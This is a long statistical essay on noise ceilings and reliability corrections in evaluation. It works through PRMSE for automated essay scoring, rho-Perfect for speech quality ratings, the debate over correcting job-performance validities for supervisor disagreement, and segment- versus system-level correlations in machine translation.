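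1. The mean squared difference between the two raters is 1.00. Both raters contribute noise to it, so half of it, 0.50, is the noise variance of one rating. The noise variance of their average is half of that, 0.25.
2. The averaged marks have a variance of 1.25. Subtracting 0.25 leaves a true-score variance of 1.00.
3. The mean squared difference between the program's marks and the averaged marks is 0.55. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.30, the mean squared difference from the true scores.
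4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.30/1.00 = 0.70.

Without the subtractions, the result would be 1 − 0.55/1.25 = 0.56. This is R², the usual measure of how well predictions fit the observed marks.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They compared one automated scorer with pairs of raters of different quality. The scorer's correlation with the raters' average rose from 0.69 when the raters correlated at 0.40 with each other to 0.86 when they correlated at 0.80. R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, but PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the known value of 0.80.

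Dividing by the noise ceiling works equally well in this example. The ceilings for the two pairs of raters are 0.76 and 0.94, and both correlations become 0.91 after division. Subtracting human agreement from the scorer's correlation, a common alternative, doesn't work, because the scorer would seem to beat the humans by 0.29 with the poor raters and by only 0.06 with the good ones.

PRMSE differs from a corrected correlation in two ways. It is on a squared scale, so a corrected correlation of 0.91 corresponds to a PRMSE of at most 0.83. It also falls if the program's marks have the wrong mean or spread. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, express this as

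PRMSE = c² − (mean of M − mean of T)² / var(T) − [c − SD(M)/SD(T)]²

where c is the corrected correlation. The worst scorers in the simulation by Loukina and colleagues correlated at 0.71 with the true scores, which would allow a PRMSE of 0.50. But their marks were much too spread out, and they predicted the true scores no better than the average mark would have.

PRMSE is highest when the program's marks vary less than the true scores, because an uncertain prediction should stay closer to the average, whereas QWK is highest when the program's marks vary as much as the human marks. For example, BERT's average correlation of 0.571 on ELLIPSE gives a corrected correlation of 0.70. With the best spread for PRMSE, both PRMSE and QWK would be 0.49. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human marks would raise QWK to 0.57 but lower PRMSE to 0.21.

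The corrected correlation stays at 0.70 whichever spread we choose, so it better shows how well the program distinguishes good essays from bad ones. PRMSE is more useful when students will receive the program's marks without adjustment. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), a study of AI systems that mark schoolwork, reports both PRMSE and QWK.

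Like the noise ceiling, PRMSE requires a second rating for some responses, but a random sample of them is enough. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-marked responses, or about 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With only 100 double-marked responses and poor raters, some of their estimates reached about 1.6, although the true PRMSE can't exceed 1.

An estimate can also be badly wrong without exceeding 1. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of 0.25. Differences in spread can't fully explain this gap, because a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.43 if both figures described the same marks and the raters' noise were random. A poor estimate of the rater noise is one possible explanation.

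To find out how high PRMSE should be, Casabianca and colleagues added noise to the automated marks for one question in an English test for schoolchildren. The original marks had a PRMSE of 0.986. With these marks, students' final scores on the shortest version of the test typically differed by 8 points from those based on human marking. When the noise lowered PRMSE to 0.464, the difference rose to 17 points, almost a quarter of the standard deviation of the final scores. The share of students placed at the same level as under human marking fell from 99% to 90%.

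They suggest 0.70 as a tentative minimum for PRMSE, based on this single question. A PRMSE of 0.70 is a very different requirement from a QWK of 0.70. BERT passes the QWK rule on ASAP with an average of 0.752, but its corrected correlation of 0.82 limits its PRMSE to about 0.67. MTAA narrowly fails the QWK rule on ELLIPSE with 0.685, yet its corrected correlation of 0.88 would allow a PRMSE of up to 0.77.

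## Speech quality ratings: unequal numbers of raters and ceilings that change with the sample

Both essay benchmarks had exactly two marks for every essay, but the number of ratings is often less consistent in datasets of recorded or synthetic speech. Listeners usually rate each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). In one dataset from *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026), a competition for programs that predict these scores, most clips had eight ratings. In other datasets the number varies from clip to clip, so some averages are noisier than others.

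Listeners also disagree more about some clips than about others, partly because of the scale itself. A clip can have a true score of 5 only if every listener gives it a 5, so listeners can't disagree at the ends of the scale and can disagree most in the middle. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, use a simple model in which the variance of a clip's ratings is (T − 1)(5 − T)/4, where T is its true score. The variance is 1.00 for a true score of 3 and 0.44 for 4.5. In 17 of the 18 speech, image and video tests they examined, raters disagreed less than the model predicts, perhaps because raters save the extreme ratings for extreme items.

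### Calculating rho-Perfect

Cumlin designed a ceiling called ρ-Perfect for data with both problems. The calculation has five steps.

1. Calculate the variance of each clip's ratings, s², dividing the sum of squared deviations by m − 1, where m is the clip's number of ratings.
2. Divide s² by m to estimate the noise variance of the clip's mean.
3. Average these noise variances over all clips.
4. Subtract that average from the variance of the clip means, which leaves an estimate of the true-score variance.
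5. Divide the result by the variance of the clip means and take the square root.

In one line,

ρ-Perfect = √{[var(clip means) − average of s²/m] / var(clip means)}

Here is an invented example with 25 ratings of five clips.

| Clip | Ratings | Mean | s² | s²/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| C | 1, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
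| D | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| E | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The average of the last column is 0.41 and the five means have a variance of 1.63. The estimated true-score variance is therefore 1.21, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.86.

The noise estimate has to give every clip equal weight, because the correlation does. Dividing the average s², 1.31, by the average number of ratings, 5, gives a noise variance of only 0.26 and a ceiling of 0.92. This ceiling is too high because the clips that listeners disagreed on most also had the fewest ratings.

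Five clips are far too few in practice. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

If every clip has the same number of ratings, the square of ρ-Perfect is exactly the one-way intraclass correlation for mean ratings, ICC(1). ICC(1) already uses the average of the clips' variances, so it doesn't need a new formula just because raters disagree more about some clips than others. ρ-Perfect matters when clips have different numbers of ratings. Like ICC(1), it treats differences in listeners' harshness as noise, so its ceiling is too low when the same panel rates every clip.

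Pieper and Voran derive the same ceiling for tests with a fixed number of ratings per clip. For datasets that publish only mean ratings, they estimate the ceiling using the average variance of a single item's ratings in their 18 tests, which was 0.64. BVCC, a widely used dataset of synthetic and converted speech, has eight ratings per clip, so the noise variance of a clip's mean should be about 0.08. The means have a variance of 0.85, which puts the ceiling at about 0.95. In the tests where they could check this estimate, it was off by at most 0.05.

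### Results on four datasets

Cumlin tested ρ-Perfect on two speech datasets, BVCC and SOMOS, and on ratings of films (MovieLens) and music (MERP). The square of ρ-Perfect should match the correlation between two independent rounds of ratings. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, and therefore split each dataset in half.

One version of the test put each rater in only one half. The other split each item's ratings equally, so the same rater could contribute to both halves. Cumlin calculated ρ-Perfect from the first half alone and compared its square with the correlation between the halves, averaging over ten random splits.

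| Dataset | Items | Average ratings per item | Split raters: ρ-Perfect² / correlation | Split ratings: ρ-Perfect² / correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | 4,974 | 8 | 0.798 / 0.801 | 0.800 / 0.800 |
| MovieLens | 1,349 | 74 | 0.734 / 0.728 | 0.710 / 0.701 |
| SOMOS | 20,100 | 18 | 0.258 / 0.297 | 0.281 / 0.281 |
| MERP | 60 | 57 | 0.499 / 0.502 | 0.478 / 0.502 |

These figures use only half of each dataset's ratings, so a metric tested against all the ratings has a higher ceiling. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the split-rating correlations and taking the square root gives ceilings of 0.94 for BVCC, 0.91 for MovieLens, 0.66 for SOMOS and 0.82 for MERP. The BVCC ceiling is close to the one from Pieper and Voran's shortcut.

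Cumlin also compared ρ-Perfect with ICC(2), the agreement form of the intraclass correlation, again for mean ratings. For three datasets, ICC(2) was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the split-rater correlation. For MovieLens, ICC(2) was 0.898 and the split-rater correlation was 0.728. If the ceiling were computed from ICC(2), a metric that correlated at 0.80 with the MovieLens half-panel averages would seem to reach 84% of its ceiling, but the correct share is about 94%.

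Cumlin suspects the uneven numbers of ratings, which range from 5 to 583 per film. This is plausible, because the usual formula uses a single number of ratings for all films. Suppose one film has 5 ratings and another has 143, an average of 74. If raters disagree equally about both films, the average noise variance of the two mean ratings is nearly eight times what it would be if each film had 74 ratings. Almost all of that variance comes from the film with 5 ratings.

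Another common check, which did even worse, correlates the average ratings from a random half of the raters with those from the whole group. Maniati, Vioni and colleagues (2022) used it in *SOMOS*, which introduced the dataset of the same name. The two sets of averages share noise, so even purely random ratings would give a correlation of about 0.71. In Cumlin's comparison, SOMOS scored 0.716 on this check, while the averages from two separate halves of its raters correlated at only 0.297.

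### What the validation could not test

The close match between ρ-Perfect and the split halves follows almost entirely from algebra, so it is weaker support than it looks. Averaged over random divisions, the covariance between the halves equals the variance of the full means minus the average of s²/m. The numerator of Cumlin's fraction has the same expected value, whatever caused the ratings. The match shows that the formula correctly summarises how much the ratings of an item vary, but it can't show that the listeners' errors are independent.

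The largest gap, on SOMOS with split raters, may come from strict or lenient people who rated many clips. Their bias shifts many of the scores in one half in the same direction. This barely affects the correlation, but ρ-Perfect treats it as noise.

Cumlin also checks directly whether the noise in the two halves is independent. If it is, its covariance for a given item should be zero, and the reported average was below 10⁻¹⁸ in every dataset. That is far too small to be an estimate from real ratings, because chance would typically move the BVCC estimate a few thousandths away from zero even if the noise were independent. It is the size of a computer's rounding error, which suggests that the calculation would give zero whatever the ratings were.

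Cumlin doesn't explain how the covariance was calculated, but such a result can easily arise by accident. For example, deviations from a half's own mean always add to zero, so multiplying every deviation in one half by every deviation in the other and summing the products gives zero for any ratings. A real test would need either true scores or many independent rounds of rating the same items.

Splitting one pool of listeners also can't reveal errors that come from the listening test itself, because both halves took the same test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, retested part of BVCC under deliberately different conditions, having new listeners rate clips from only the best 50%, 25%, 12% or 6% of the original 187 systems. One system's average fell by 1.28 points in these tests. People tend to use the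 whole scale whatever they hear, so the same clip can get a lower rating when the clips around it are better.

The eleven best systems appeared in all four new tests, which makes it possible to compare their clips' new and original averages.

| Systems in the new test | New ratings per clip | Correlation with the original averages |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 4 | 0.53 |
| Best 25% | 8 | 0.38 |
| Best 12% | 12 | 0.31 |
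| Best 6% | 12 | 0.20 |

The correlation fell by more than half as the number of ratings grew from 4 to 12. It should have risen if random noise were the only problem, so the other clips in a test must affect how people rate each one. A ceiling calculated from one listening test applies to that kind of test, and may be much too high for a metric whose users care about quality in a different setting.

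### Why similar clips have a lower ceiling

The ceiling also depends on which clips are in the sample. A set of clips of similar quality has less true-score variance (range restriction), so the same amount of rater noise makes up a larger share of the total variance and the ceiling is lower.

The next table uses the BVCC noise variance of 0.08 and a made-up metric whose score is the true score plus an independent error with a variance of 0.20. The accuracy of the listeners and the metric stays the same from row to row.

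| Clips | True-score variance | Noise ceiling | Raw correlation | Share of own ceiling | Share of full-set ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 89% | 89% |
| Similar clips | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 71% | 63% |
| Very similar clips | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 45% | 29% |

The ceiling for the very similar clips is 0.62. Using the full set's ceiling of 0.95 would overstate how far a better metric could raise the correlation above 0.28. The corrected correlation also falls, from 0.89 to 0.45, because the metric's errors are large compared with the differences between the similar clips. This drop therefore doesn't show that the metric makes larger errors on these clips.

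This matters for Cumlin's results with DNSMOS Pro. *Leveraging LLMs for Scalable Non-intrusive Speech Quality Assessment* (2025) describes DNSMOS Pro as a neural network that uses a spectrogram to predict a clip's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. Cumlin tested it on 2,500 clips from the NISQA dataset, each with five ratings, and calculated a separate ceiling for each subset.

| Clips | Correlation | ρ-Perfect | Share of own ceiling | Share of full-set ceiling | Share expected from range alone |
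|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% | 92% | – |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| Bursty distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% | 41% | 57% |

Using 0.954 for every subset would make the network look much worse on clean and bursty clips than it is. Cumlin avoids this and concludes that lower reliability explains part of the drop on clean clips, but that the network might also have room to improve. For bursty clips, Cumlin suggests that both a better model and more reliable ratings would help.

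The last column shows the share expected if rater noise and the network's errors have the same variance in every subset, so that only the spread of true scores changes. Under that assumption, the full-set figures imply that the network's errors have about twice the variance of the noise in a mean of five ratings. In the bursty clips, a ceiling of 0.701 means that the true scores vary about as much as that noise. The expected share is therefore √[1/(1 + 2)], or about 57%, almost exactly what Cumlin found.

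The network may therefore be no worse at judging bursty distortion than at judging anything else. We can't be sure, because we can't tell from the ceilings whether the subsets have less true-score variance, more noise or both. Clean clips, for instance, probably have less noise than average, since many of them should be rated near the top of the scale. Publishing the variance of the means and the average noise variance for each subset would resolve this uncertainty.

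Some researchers calculate separate ceilings but leave out the square root. *A Large-Scale Database and Predictive Model of Listener-Rated Ease of Speech Understanding* (2026), a study of hearing aids, reports that its model reached the ceiling in loud scenes (both were 0.89) but fell short in quiet ones (0.79, with a ceiling of 0.85). It describes calculating split-half reliability but doesn't mention taking the square root. If the reported ceilings are reliabilities, the correct ceilings are 0.94 for loud scenes and 0.92 for quiet ones, and the model reached 94% and 86% of them.

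### Harder tests as synthetic speech improves

Range restriction is becoming more common in speech research because the systems researchers want to compare are now all fairly good. In SOMOS, an early example, the synthetic clips all have the same voice and the same final sound-generating component, so they differ mainly in features such as rhythm and intonation. The ratings are also noisy. Maniati and colleagues recruited listeners online, and only about 60% of the completed pages of ratings passed all their quality checks. The narrow range and the noise help explain why a single SOMOS rating has a reliability of only about 0.04.

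The best program they trained and tested on all the ratings correlated at 0.296 with the average ratings of individual clips. They attribute such low scores to the programs' limited acoustic information. That may be right, since 0.296 is only about 45% of the SOMOS ceiling of 0.66. But it is 31% of the BVCC ceiling, and using that ceiling would make the room for improvement look much larger than it is.

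The 2024 VoiceMOS competition deliberately tested programs on narrow ranges of quality, using some of Cooper and Yamagishi's new ratings. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard program's correlation for individual clips fell from 0.508 on the best 25% of systems to 0.422 on the best 12%. The narrower set had twelve ratings per clip and the wider set had eight, so fewer ratings can't explain the drop. The ceiling on the narrower set is probably at least 0.654, well above 0.422, because another team's program reached that correlation on the same clips.

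Ratings of the newest commercial systems may contain very little signal. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested how often metrics give the higher score to the clip in a pair that listeners prefer, where guessing is right half the time. One metric, UTMOSv2, was right for 90% of the BVCC pairs but only 53% of the pairs from four commercial systems. When the researchers added loud noise to a clean clip, the metrics scored the original higher 99.8% of the time, so they still worked on clean speech.

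Asonitis and colleagues use the share of individual listeners who agree with the majority as the human ceiling, which is 0.887 for BVCC and 0.764 for the commercial systems. This is the level of a single listener, and three metrics exceed it on BVCC. They measured the ceiling only on pairs with a clear majority, but tested the metrics on harder pairs too.

Their other measurement is more useful for finding the limit. They randomly split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into halves, and the two halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. A metric that always picked the clip preferred by the wider population would match one half's majority between 53% and 62% of the time. It would reach 62% if all pairs were equally difficult, and 53% if listeners agreed completely about a few pairs and were evenly split on the rest. The limit for the majority of all fifteen listeners would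 be somewhat higher, but probably well below 76%.

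## Supervisors' ratings of job performance: which reliability to correct for

Personnel psychologists check whether a selection test picks good employees by correlating test scores with supervisors' ratings of job performance. They call this correlation the test's validity. Often only one supervisor knows an employee's work well, so many validity studies depend on a single noisy rating per person. For decades, researchers have corrected validities for the noise in the ratings alone, and they mostly agree on the formula. They disagree about which reliability to use in it, and the choice can change a corrected validity by a quarter.

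### Three estimates for the same kind of rating

The usual reliability figure comes from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), a meta-analysis of ratings of overall performance and ten of its dimensions. It compared inter-rater reliability with two kinds of reliability within one rater. The table gives the results for supervisors' ratings of overall performance and shows how correcting for each reliability changes a raw validity of 0.30.

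| What the estimate compares | Samples | Employees | Reliability | Noise ceiling | 0.30 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supervisors | 40 | 14,650 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| One supervisor's ratings at two times | 12 | 1,374 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| The items on one supervisor's form | 89 | 17,899 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

Correcting with 0.52 implies that the test accounts for 17% of the true-score variance, while correcting with 0.81 implies 11%.

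The estimates differ because lasting differences between supervisors count as error in the inter-rater estimate but not in the estimate from the same supervisor rating twice. Temporary influences, such as a supervisor's bad mood, count as error in both.

If reliability is estimated from a second rating by the same supervisor, real changes in the employee's work between the two ratings also count as error. Internal consistency gives the highest of the three estimates, because a supervisor's bad mood lowers every item on the form and so looks like agreement between the items.

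In every comparison, Viswesvaran and colleagues found that reliability was lower between raters than within one rater. They concluded that researchers who correct with the within-rater figures get biased results. That conclusion depends on treating lasting differences between supervisors as error, which other psychologists dispute.

### Splitting the variance

In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, the researcher estimates several sources of variance together and then decides which of them belong to the true score. Suppose several supervisors rate the same employees on two dates, and a single rating has a variance of 1.

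1. Ratings of an employee by different supervisors on different dates share only what supervisors agree on. If their covariance is 0.52, that is the variance of the shared view.
2. Ratings by the same supervisor on different dates also share that supervisor's lasting views. If their covariance is 0.81, lasting differences between supervisors account for 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29.
3. The remaining 0.19 comes from passing lapses.
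4. Because every supervisor rated the same employees, differences between the supervisors' average ratings show how much of the 0.29 is harshness. The rest consists of opinions about particular employees.

The example uses the 1996 estimates, which came from different samples, so the split is only rough. The division of the 0.29 in the next table is invented. The last two columns assume that each employee in the validity study has a different supervisor.

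| Source of variance | Share | Two supervisors | Same supervisor again |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the employee that supervisors share | 0.52 | true score | true score |
| Harshness of the supervisor | 0.09 | error | true score |
| Supervisor's lasting opinion of this employee | 0.20 | error | true score |
| Passing lapses | 0.19 | error | error |
| Reliability | | 0.52 | 0.81 |

If one supervisor rated everybody, harshness would not affect the correlation, and the inter-rater reliability would be 0.52/0.91, or 0.57.

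Averaging one supervisor's monthly ratings of the same employee over many years would remove the passing lapses but not the lasting differences. The reliability of that average as a measure of the shared view could never exceed 0.52/0.81 = 0.64, whereas averaging one rating from each of two supervisors gives 0.68.

Both corrected validities can be right because 0.42 estimates how well the test predicts the view that supervisors share, while 0.33 estimates how well it predicts one supervisor's settled opinion. If the test is unrelated to supervisors' personal preferences, either figure can be calculated from the other: 0.42 × √(0.52/0.81) ≈ 0.33.

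The limit on an automatic metric's correlation with one supervisor's ratings would rise from 0.72 to 0.90 if the metric could learn that supervisor's preferences from earlier ratings.

### Are lasting differences between supervisors error?

Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, reject the standard correction. They argue that differences between raters are systematic, so we shouldn't treat them as random measurement error. Supervisors hold different positions, have different relationships with the employee and may have political reasons for a high or low rating. Two supervisors are therefore not interchangeable the way two versions of a test are.

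Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, illustrate the objection with an employee whom one supervisor sees dealing with clients and another sees managing logistics. Suppose both supervisors rate what they see without any error. Their ratings correlate at only 0.52, because people who are good with clients are not always good at logistics. A test correlates at 0.30 with each rating. If the two tasks make up the whole job and matter equally, overall performance is the average of the two ratings, and the test's correlation with it is

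(0.30 + 0.30) / √(2 + 2 × 0.52) = 0.34

The standard correction gives 0.42, which is too high because it treats a real difference in performance as noise.

Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014), in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, answer that companies use selection tests to benefit the organisation, not one supervisor, so the test should predict what any possible supervisor would see in the employee. This is convincing if employees often change supervisors and tasks. It works less well for the two-task job, because the company needs both tasks done and what the two ratings share leaves out some of the performance the company cares about.

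Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) replied directly to Murphy and DeShon in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*. They accuse their critics of confusing validity with reliability. Validity concerns whether the supervisors' shared view reflects actual performance, while reliability concerns only how far another supervisor would give the same ratings.

Their best argument seems to be that classical test theory can treat lasting preferences as error, not just momentary lapses. A supervisor may favour talkative people for twenty years, but if other supervisors don't, that preference is noise in a measure of the supervisors' shared view. When employees get their supervisors more or less at random, such preferences are also unrelated to the test scores, which is the only condition the correction places on errors.

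Schmidt and colleagues also claim that Murphy and DeShon's position would leave psychology with no usable measurement models. That seems too strong, since generalizability theory lets a researcher state which differences count as performance and which as error. In a rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon defend this approach as more realistic than treating raters as parallel tests. They argue that a measurement model should fit what we know about how people produce ratings. However, few companies have the data this approach requires.

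Murphy and DeShon show that inter-rater correlations can be too high as well as too low. For example, two supervisors might rely on the same office gossip. Spearman had already warned that such shared errors make the correction too small.

### Evidence on why supervisors disagree

If supervisors disagree because they see different things, we would expect two supervisors to agree more with each other than with the employee's colleagues. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2002) tested this by meta-analysis in *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions*. Their results generally suggested that raters at the same level of an organisation disagree as much as raters at different levels. After separating out the difficulty of the rating task, they found that supervisors and colleagues were judging the same thing when they rated overall performance.

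This counts against the idea that a rater's position explains much of the disagreement. But it doesn't rule out the client-and-logistics explanation, because two people at the same level may also see different parts of the job.

Jackson and colleagues cite contrary evidence from fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters often watch the same person at the same time and in the same setting. Provisional estimates put their inter-rater reliability at around 0.8, much higher than 0.52. A good deal of the usual disagreement may therefore arise because raters see different work. However, if the employee has an unusually bad day, raters who watch together both see it, so their agreement overstates how well they have measured the employee's normal performance.

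Jackson and colleagues also used generalizability theory to analyse two sets of supervisors' ratings, covering 392 and 342 employees. General differences between employees accounted for more than 27% of the variance and effects related to the rater for more than 49%. Differences between dimensions of performance, such as teamwork and communication, accounted for only 1% to 11%. So the rater-related variance, whose status is disputed, was larger than the variance that everyone accepts as true score.

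No one knows how much of the rater-related variance reflects real performance, because studies rarely vary the setting in which supervisors observe employees. The researchers used a rough estimate from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates perform exercises. They found that counting even a moderate part of this variance as real raised reliability considerably. In the invented variance table, counting half of the variance from supervisors' lasting opinions as real would raise reliability from 0.52 to 0.62 and lower the corrected validity from 0.42 to 0.38.

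They don't accept that all rater-related variance is useful information, since even highly trained assessors in standardised settings make known errors. The right reliability to correct for is probably between 0.52 and 0.81, but no one has yet shown where in that range it falls.

### When several tests explain too much

LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, criticize the routine use of the correction on different grounds. Earlier research had suggested that tests account for at most about 16% of the variance in job performance. Many recent studies report that a single predictor accounts for 16% to 36%. LeBreton and colleagues argue that much of this apparent progress comes from correcting with very low reliabilities rather than from better tests.

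To expose the problem, they corrected the validities of several predictors and calculated how much variance the predictors would explain together. The total looked suspiciously high. Correcting with 0.52 can produce such a total because it multiplies every validity by 1.39, and therefore multiplies the share of variance explained by 1.92, however many predictors there are.

Their four main predictors were general mental ability, work samples (in which applicants do part of the job), structured interviews and integrity tests. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 summary gives these corrected validities of 0.51, 0.54, 0.51 and 0.41. If the four were unrelated, they would together account for 98% of the true-score variance in job performance, leaving almost nothing for training, health, management or luck to explain.

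Shen and colleagues reply that predictors overlap more than people expect. They cite a review of more than 200 meta-analyses in which the average correlation between variables was 0.27. If each pair of the four predictors correlated at 0.30, the total would fall from 98% to 52%, which is high but not absurd. LeBreton and colleagues listed 24 other variables related to performance, but Shen and colleagues point out that an employer can't know some of these when hiring, such as how much support a person will get from co-workers.

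An impossible total would show that there is an error somewhere in the calculation, but not necessarily in the reliability. The correlations between the predictors could be wrong, or the adjustments researchers often make for range restriction. LeBreton and colleagues have a better reason to distrust low reliabilities, because errors in them change the corrected value more, as in Spearman's example. For a raw validity of 0.30, using a reliability of 0.42 instead of 0.52 raises the corrected validity from 0.42 to 0.46, about twice the effect of using 0.70 instead of 0.80.

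Shen and colleagues also argue in favour of the correction that it doesn't change which test looks best when all the tests are validated against equally reliable ratings, because it multiplies every validity by the same number. The correction can change the comparison when the ratings differ in reliability. They put the ceiling at 0.65 for peer ratings and 0.72 for supervisor ratings, so two tests with the same raw validity aren't necessarily equally good if one was validated against peer ratings and the other against supervisor ratings.

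### From 0.52 to 0.65

Shen and colleagues defended 0.52 as the best available estimate and listed others between 0.45 and 0.60. Ten years later, Winny Shen co-authored a meta-analysis that challenged that estimate, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). It combined 132 independent samples and found an average inter-rater reliability of 0.65.

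The new analysis had more samples and weighted them differently. A 1990 study by Rothstein supplied most of the employees behind the 0.52. Zhou and colleagues used a method that allows for real differences between studies, which keeps very large samples from dominating the average. As an illustration, suppose one study of 10,000 employees finds a reliability of 0.50 and nine studies of 100 employees each find 0.70. Weighting by the number of employees gives an average of 0.52, while weighting the studies equally gives 0.68.

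With a reliability of 0.65, the raw validity of 0.30 becomes 0.37 instead of 0.42. The next table applies the new estimate to the 1998 validities, leaving the other adjustments unchanged. The column for 0.80 comes from Shen and colleagues, who included it to show the effect of a much higher reliability. The bottom row again uses an assumed correlation of 0.30 among the predictors.

| Selection method | No correction for rater noise | Reliability 0.52 | Reliability 0.65 | Reliability 0.80 |
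|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| General mental ability | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Structured interview | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Integrity test | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained by all four | 27% | 52% | 42% | 34% |

If 0.65 is the right reliability, every validity that researchers corrected with 0.52 shrinks by about 11%, and the share of variance explained shrinks by a fifth. This supports LeBreton and colleagues' suspicion that the old corrections were too large, but it doesn't support abandoning the correction.

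The new figure doesn't settle the argument about lasting differences, because it is still based on agreement between supervisors, which treats those differences as error. It may also be too low for the supervisor who knows an employee best. If that supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.65 and a more distant manager's have a reliability of 0.42, the two sets of ratings will correlate at √(0.65 × 0.42), or about 0.52. Using 0.52 instead of 0.65 to correct the closer supervisor's ratings would overcorrect them.

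Zhou and colleagues themselves advise against using one overall average. They found a reliability of 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and recommend correcting with a figure for the specific job or from the company's own data. Using separate reliabilities can reverse a comparison. Suppose one test has a raw validity of 0.30 for managers and another has 0.32 for other employees. The second test looks better if both are corrected with the same reliability, but correcting each with its own group's reliability puts the first slightly ahead, at 0.40 to 0.39.

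A company's own reliability estimate fits its supervisors and jobs best, but it may be very imprecise. If two supervisors rate each of 60 employees and their ratings correlate at 0.65, the 95% confidence interval for the reliability runs from about 0.47 to 0.78. With a raw validity of 0.30, that uncertainty alone means the corrected validity could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.44. This range includes the corrected values for reliabilities of both 0.52 and 0.65.

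## Machine translation: noisy judgements of segments and of whole systems

In machine translation, people usually rate one segment at a time, meaning a sentence or a short paragraph, and researchers average these ratings to compare whole translation systems. Researchers can therefore test a metric at two levels. At the segment level, they ask whether it gives higher scores to better translations. At the system level, they average its scores over all the segments a system translated and ask whether better systems get higher averages. The same metric often correlates weakly with human ratings at the segment level and strongly at the system level, partly because of rater noise.

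### What averaging does to the noise

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured the noise in ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition for metrics. In 2019, single judgements on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 28.81. Rater noise, estimated from repeated judgements of the same translation, had a standard deviation of 21.42. This leaves a standard deviation of 19.27 for the true scores, since the variances add (830 = 459 + 371). One judgement of a segment therefore has a reliability of 371/830 = 0.45 and a noise ceiling of 0.67.

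Now suppose the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points (a variance of 9), and raters judge the same 1,500 segments once for each system. Averaging over the segments reduces the noise variance from 459 to 459/1,500 = 0.31. The reliability of a system's average is therefore 9/(9 + 0.31) = 0.97.

Suppose also that a metric's scores correlate at 0.50 with the true scores of segments. We can treat each metric score as the true score plus an error with a variance of 1,113. Most of the error varies from segment to segment, but a small part, with a variance of 2.25, is a fixed bias for or against a particular system, perhaps because of that system's style. Averaging over segments removes nearly all of the varying error but none of the bias.

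| | True-score variance | Rater noise | Noise ceiling | Metric's error | Metric and true scores | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment | 371 | 459 | 0.67 | 1,113 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| System average | 9 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 2.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Both rows describe the same metric and the same raters. The raw correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.85 because averaging reduces both the noise in the ratings and the metric's own errors. Correcting for rater noise removes only the first effect, so the corrected correlation still rises from 0.50 to 0.87.

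Averaging doesn't always raise the ceiling, because it shrinks the true-score variance as well as the noise. Here that variance falls from 371 to 9, since every system produces both good and bad translations. The system-level ceiling would be 0.67 again with only 41 segments per system, or with all 1,500 segments if the systems' true averages had a standard deviation of only half a point.

### A correlation from nine systems

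A system-level correlation has only one data point per system. With nine systems, an observed correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.97, which narrows to 0.60 to 0.95 with 15 systems. Rating more segments per system reduces the noise in each data point but doesn't add data points. A segment-level correlation of 0.33 from 2,000 independent translations has an interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

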